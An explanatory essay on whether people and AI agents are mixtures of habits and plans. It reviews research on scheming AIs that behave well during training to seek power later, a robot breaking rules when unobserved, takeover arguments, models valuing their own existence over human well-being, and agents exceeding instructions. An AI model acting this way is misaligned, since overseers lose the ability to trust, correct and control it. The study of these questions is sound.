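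These results show what people find believable, which may differ from how people behave. The simulated people relied more on habit under stress because Bao and colleagues designed them to, but the 2025 experiment on acute stress found no such shift in real people. The habits also came from a list, so their presence in the simulation is not a finding. The judges did not have to predict what any particular person would do next.

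Even a simulation that matched real people closely would not prove that the brain has two systems. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot that uses most of the same machinery for habitual and goal-directed actions. Both kinds of action come from one network, which receives a signal that the researchers call an intention. When the robot has no goal, the program draws the intention from a general distribution, and the robot acts from habit. When it has a goal, the program adjusts the intention until the predicted result matches the goal.

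Better prediction is therefore only weak evidence for a mixture unless the comparison is fair. Researchers would have to train one-controller and multi-controller models of similar flexibility on the same data, then see which better predicts people's behaviour after a change that is not in that data. The first weeks on semaglutide would be a good test, because the drug changes people's appetites without giving them new information about food.

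## Whether artificial agents will be mixtures too

Engineers can build an artificial agent with both urges and plans. Bao and colleagues gave their simulated people a list of habits. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) designed agents, such as drones, that learn to respond to radio signals much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell. In simulations, these agents adapted faster than agents that learned only from the results of their own actions.

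It is less clear whether agents will become mixtures when nobody designs them that way. Many predictions of disaster from AI assume that a powerful agent will be a consequentialist, which chooses actions by their predicted effects. Such an agent would find power useful for almost any goal, as in the takeover argument about humans. But people are intelligent and most of them don't behave like this, so perhaps intelligent machines won't either.

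### Reflexes first, plans later

Alexander suspects that early artificial agents will have weak wills, as people do. In *Willpower, Human and Machine* he imagines a program that learns by gradient descent, a method that makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers, each of which slightly improves its performance. The first changes produce the equivalent of reflexes. Control then shifts gradually to a planner that develops later. If the shift is incomplete when training ends, the agent will sometimes follow a reflex when the planner's choice would have been better. Alexander thinks single-minded machines will probably come eventually. He has no experiment to support this account, and he takes the idea of a planner forming inside a network from other people's theories.

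The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) why the shift might never be complete. He describes a spectrum from brittle rules, which stop serving their apparent goal when circumstances change a little, to flexible pursuit of a goal by whatever means work. He puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar.

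Carlsmith argues that new situations favour reasoning, while the need to act quickly in familiar ones favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts often beats one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in another market. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a rule of thumb gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time in familiar situations and 30 per cent of the time in new ones, while slower reasoning is right 90 per cent of the time in both. If n is the share of situations that are new, the rule does better overall when

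0.95(1 − n) + 0.3n > 0.9,

which means when fewer than about one situation in 13 is new. Even a very capable agent might therefore keep many rules of thumb if most of its work were routine.

A messy agent of this kind might also be worse at pretending. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because compassion will distract Bob and make him handle the animals too gently. If AIs' values and skills are similarly tangled, an AI that behaves well only as part of a secret plan may do its job worse than one that likes the work. Carlsmith adds that some people, such as spies, perform very well in jobs they hate, and that messy agents can still seek power, as humans do.

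### Why planning might take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the human case. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he accepted that people are not perfect consequentialists, but argued that they can steer the future only because something inside them resembles consequentialism. He compared this to the way people learn about the world. Nobody changes their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but people form accurate beliefs to the extent that their thinking comes close to it. If he is right, a machine much better than people at achieving difficult things will also be closer to a pure planner.

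Yudkowsky also thinks that training will tend to find planners, because a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and a search will probably find a general method that helps with all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. Ngo thought that machines might instead come to understand the world far better than people do while having weaker large-scale motivations. He also suggested that following rules comes fairly naturally to minds. Yudkowsky doubted this because, if it were true, bureaucracies with rulebooks would work much better than they do.

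Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about the part of an agent that does the difficult work, but much less convincing about the rest. An agent can plan one project very well even if the rest of its behavior doesn't serve a single goal. The engineers who sent people to the Moon, for example, had to plan extremely well, but they presumably still lost their tempers and overate.

In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power. In his view, they assume that a model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex.

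One critic replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, observable in markets, biology and war, and doesn't depend on any particular model's personality. On this view, today's models don't seek power much because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic argued that a model that never sought power would be too weak for what its makers wanted, or somebody could easily build a stronger one that did.

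A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. Taking over the world might slightly increase the chance that a piece of software gets written, and the agent might understand this. But if training has taught it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists, it will just think about the code. Similarly, a person can find no flaw in an argument for seizing power and still not want to act on it. The defender added that experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, and that reasoning from consequences is often the mark of a novice. The critic thought expert performance in such fields was poor evidence, since people fail at planning for many reasons, and that fierce competition with few limits better shows what planning can do.

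The defender is right that an incentive does not automatically become a motive. The critic's best argument is that competition between developers could favour relentless planners even if most developers didn't want to build them, much as farmers displaced foragers without anyone choosing that outcome. This would make planners more common over time, but it would not make every capable agent a planner. An agent can also do harm without wanting power for its own sake. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went well beyond their instructions.

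### Restraint that depends on approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, expects powerful AIs to be ruthless consequentialists, so he has to explain why most humans are not. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), he proposed that the reason is an inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward. If I am talking to Zoe, I feel good when she seems pleased with me and bad when she seems upset with me. The reward then extends to times when Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think, so people take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

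Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would have this effect on a machine. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes predicts that the robot will learn to want her to notice it following rules, and will break them when she isn't looking. Approval Reward works differently because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. A man can feel ashamed as soon as he thinks about stealing from a friend.

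Byrnes thinks urges and plans both come from the brain's rewards. The desires that people endorse come mostly from Approval Reward, and the other rewards mostly produce what people call urges. On this account, the man at the office party wants cake because it tastes good, and wants to keep to his diet largely because people he admires would respect him for it. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being a doctor, so something has to make the class appealing now. Byrnes thinks it is nearly always pride in being someone who is going to be a doctor.

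If he is right, human planning depends much more on a drive than most versions of the mixture view suggest. But he offers only examples as evidence, without measurements, and the brain cells he thinks are responsible are hypothetical. His theory also has to explain people who carefully plan things that nobody they know would admire, such as an embezzler who spends years hiding a theft. He acknowledges that some people have little Approval Reward and that endorsed desires sometimes have other sources. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether people find it much harder to keep a resolution when they have to hide it from everyone they respect.

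What the theory predicts about machines depends on how people build them:

| Kind of machine | Would it have something like Approval Reward? | Byrnes's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | To some extent | It learns largely by imitating people, who have it |
| Agent that learns from rewards | Only if programmers put it in | Nobody yet knows how to write it, and rivals may not bother |
| Agent that maximises a fixed measure of value | No | The usual theory of such agents has no place for it |

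Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict huge amounts of human text. Byrnes doesn't know whether their restraint would last as they became more powerful. He expects the most powerful AIs to be of the second kind, so he takes little comfort from how language models behave today. Someone who expects language models to keep improving has more reason to be hopeful.

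### Whether safe motives have to be human

In a later essay, Carlsmith questions whether machines need human-like motives to be safe. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, agrees that AIs may well have strange drives, and that an enormously powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal could produce an outcome worthless to humans.

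But he thinks developers should try to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, rather than AIs they would trust to run the world. The motives that matter most for this are about actions, such as an aversion to deceiving people, and they need not be perfect. Image-recognition programs make some mistakes that no human would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes. An AI's aversion to deception could fail in equally odd ways and still hold in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets.

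Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its best honest option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failing, and how ambitious it is for power. A simple calculation shows how they might combine. Let q be the chance that a rogue plan succeeds. The AI behaves if

satisfaction > q × ambition − (1 − q) × fear of failure − aversion.

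Suppose satisfaction is 2, fear of failure is 4 and q is 0.5. If ambition is 10, an aversion of just over 1 is enough to keep the AI honest. If ambition is 100, the aversion has to be more than 46. An AI with modest ambitions can therefore be safe with fairly weak scruples, but one with a grand long-term goal needs extremely strong ones.

This gives automatic responses a different role from the one they have in most of the human evidence, where they stop people from doing what they have good reason to do. The idea of robbing a sleeping stranger repels most people before they reason about whether to do it. A machine with similar reactions could be safer than one that considered every option on its merits. But its reactions could also push it towards harm, so weakness of will is reassuring only if the impulses that override the machine's reasoning are good ones.

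Carlsmith admits that an AI with a long-term goal might find a harmful method that its scruples do not cover. Strange motives would also make the AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on drives that nobody understands to make machines smarter than humans refuse power, though he thinks this is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

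### How training differs from evolution

Human evolution, which much of this debate uses as a guide to machines, differs from the training of language models in several ways. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness for natural selection to act on, but a language model learns from human text what honesty and helpfulness mean before developers try to make it honest and helpful. Carlsmith points out that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but its developers can at least train it toward a concept it already has.

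A language model may also come to resemble a mixture just by copying people. People's writing contains broken resolutions, outbursts and excuses, and a program that predicts text well has to predict these too. When Centaur played the two-step task, some of its games looked partly habitual, although nobody had built habits into it. A mixture copied from people would not be evidence that intelligence in general comes with urges.

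Training can also remove a reflex that causes trouble, whereas a person keeps the hunger they inherited. Suppose that each time a reflex reduces a network's reward, training weakens it by 0.1 per cent. A reflex that misfires 5,000 times in training keeps less than 1 per cent of its original strength, but one that misfires only ten times keeps 99 per cent. If so, the reflexes that remain would tend to be those that training rarely tested. The agent might then look to its developers like a nearly pure planner until it met a situation unlike anything in its training.

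However, more training does not always improve an agent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued training makes an agent's desires fit its rewards more and more closely, including any mistakes in the rewards. If an AI sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught and gains from it, training will teach it that secretly breaking rules is good.

Byrnes asks why the same thing doesn't happen to people. He imagines a powerful being who offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering distresses him. He suggests that the brain learns and adjusts compassion only when other people are present, so experience with distant victims doesn't wear it away. Developers could try to protect an AI's good motives by stopping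 some of its desires from changing, but if they did this too early, the AI might apply those desires badly in new situations.

People also avoid experiences that would change their desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. An AI that understood its own training might protect its goals in the same way, which would be good if its goals were good but dangerous if they weren't.

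Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account in December 2025 of which motives training selects. They treat a model's motives as patterns that compete to influence its behaviour, and a pattern gains influence when training rewards the behaviour it causes. Three very different kinds of AI could do equally well:

- one that wants reward, or something closely tied to it
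- one that wants something else in the long run, and behaves well so that it will later have the power to get it
- one with a jumble of motives that happen to add up to well-rewarded behaviour

The last of these is a mixture. All three could behave identically during training, so developers can't tell from good behaviour there which kind of AI they have built. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem, and combines tests of what models do with an examination of what happens inside them.

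### Whether models have consistent preferences

Researchers have begun to measure how closely language models resemble agents with stable goals. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model just favoured the first option.

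They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could predict each model's choices. On this scale, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ, and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

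Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 unit more than y on average, and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The scale fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop real value systems as they grow, including some disturbing ones, such as valuing their own existence above human well-being.

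But a model can give consistent answers about its preferences without planning to satisfy them. The man on a diet might say every Sunday that he values health above cake, and then eat cake every Wednesday. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect what they do. Models were offered outcomes they had said they strongly preferred, in return for high-quality work. In every task and for every model, their work was no better than when they were offered something they disliked or nothing.

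Perhaps the models were already performing as well as they could, or doubted that they would get the reward. Still, the result makes it hard to treat their answers as evidence of goals that drive their behaviour. The models may have other motives that the questions did not reveal.

Models are also less consistent when researchers ask for numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale of value could reproduce any model's judgements well. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so these results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, but they suggest that a model can be consistent on one kind of question and not on another.

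### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested something closer to Salamon's complaint that people pursue their goals in ways that hardly work. They defined goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal. A model's score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

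For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If it chose blocks at random, the tower would average 15 centimetres, and if it fully used its measuring skills, the tower would be 17. If it builds a tower of 16.5 centimetres, its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The researchers tested eight models in a simulated world with three to five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement of a block was typically wrong by about a tenth of its height. A model could measure a block any number of times, and the average of 16 measurements would typically be wrong by only a fortieth of the height. They first tested each skill separately, then used the results to estimate how well a model could do when combining them.

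Most models fell short of using their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The amount of text they had to keep track of did not explain the difference. The models ranked similarly across tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly general about them.

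In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did something that looks a lot like weakness of will. It measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them, a difference far too small to trust. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built poor towers. However, what a model writes doesn't always reflect what causes its behaviour, so Gemini may not have had anything like a resolution to measure again.

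A single planner could also behave like this. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often train models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model may be weighing accuracy against speed, as Stigler and Becker's shopper weighs a better price against the trouble of searching. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of using its full abilities. In another task, some of the weaker models got stuck measuring the same block over and over. That looks more like a habit than a plan, so persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal.

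All of these tests used one simple world and models that are now more than a year old. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the world's responses instead of waiting for them. Newer agents can work for hours on difficult tasks, so they probably use their abilities much more fully.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how models fail when they do fail. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes don't serve any goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

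error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 0 and a model outputs 2 every time, its squared error is 4, all of it from bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it outputs 2 half the time and −2 the other half, its squared error is still 4, but its average is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1.

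Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were less consistent.

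The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster as size increased. The networks seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers concluded that advanced AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

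In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 3 comes from variance, and a large one has an error of 1, of which 0.9 comes from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 30 to 90 per cent, yet the large model is more accurate and its answers vary less. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks that most of the experiments showed larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same. The researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence.

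*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one can make many seem plausible. The spread of answers would then come from the questions and not from models losing track of their goals. Another difficulty for the finding is that models can correct some of this variation. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo what it has done.

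Even if these findings hold up, urges are not the same as inconsistent mistakes, because an urge can cause the same mistake every time. If a man eats cake at every party despite his diet, Hägele and colleagues' method would count his error as bias. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay behind the paper, noticed a related problem, which is that a thermostat counts as highly coherent even though it only reacts to temperature. A machine that runs on a few reliable reflexes might therefore look more like a determined planner than a person does.

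Adapting the human experiments would be a better way to look for weak-willed machines. Researchers could train an agent to respond to a signal that usually leads to reward, then give it a task where responding to the signal makes it fail. If the agent could state the new rule and had every reason to follow it, but still kept responding, it would be much like the players who could not hold still even when they needed to in order to win. Researchers could also tell an agent halfway through a job that nobody wants the result any more, and see whether it stops.
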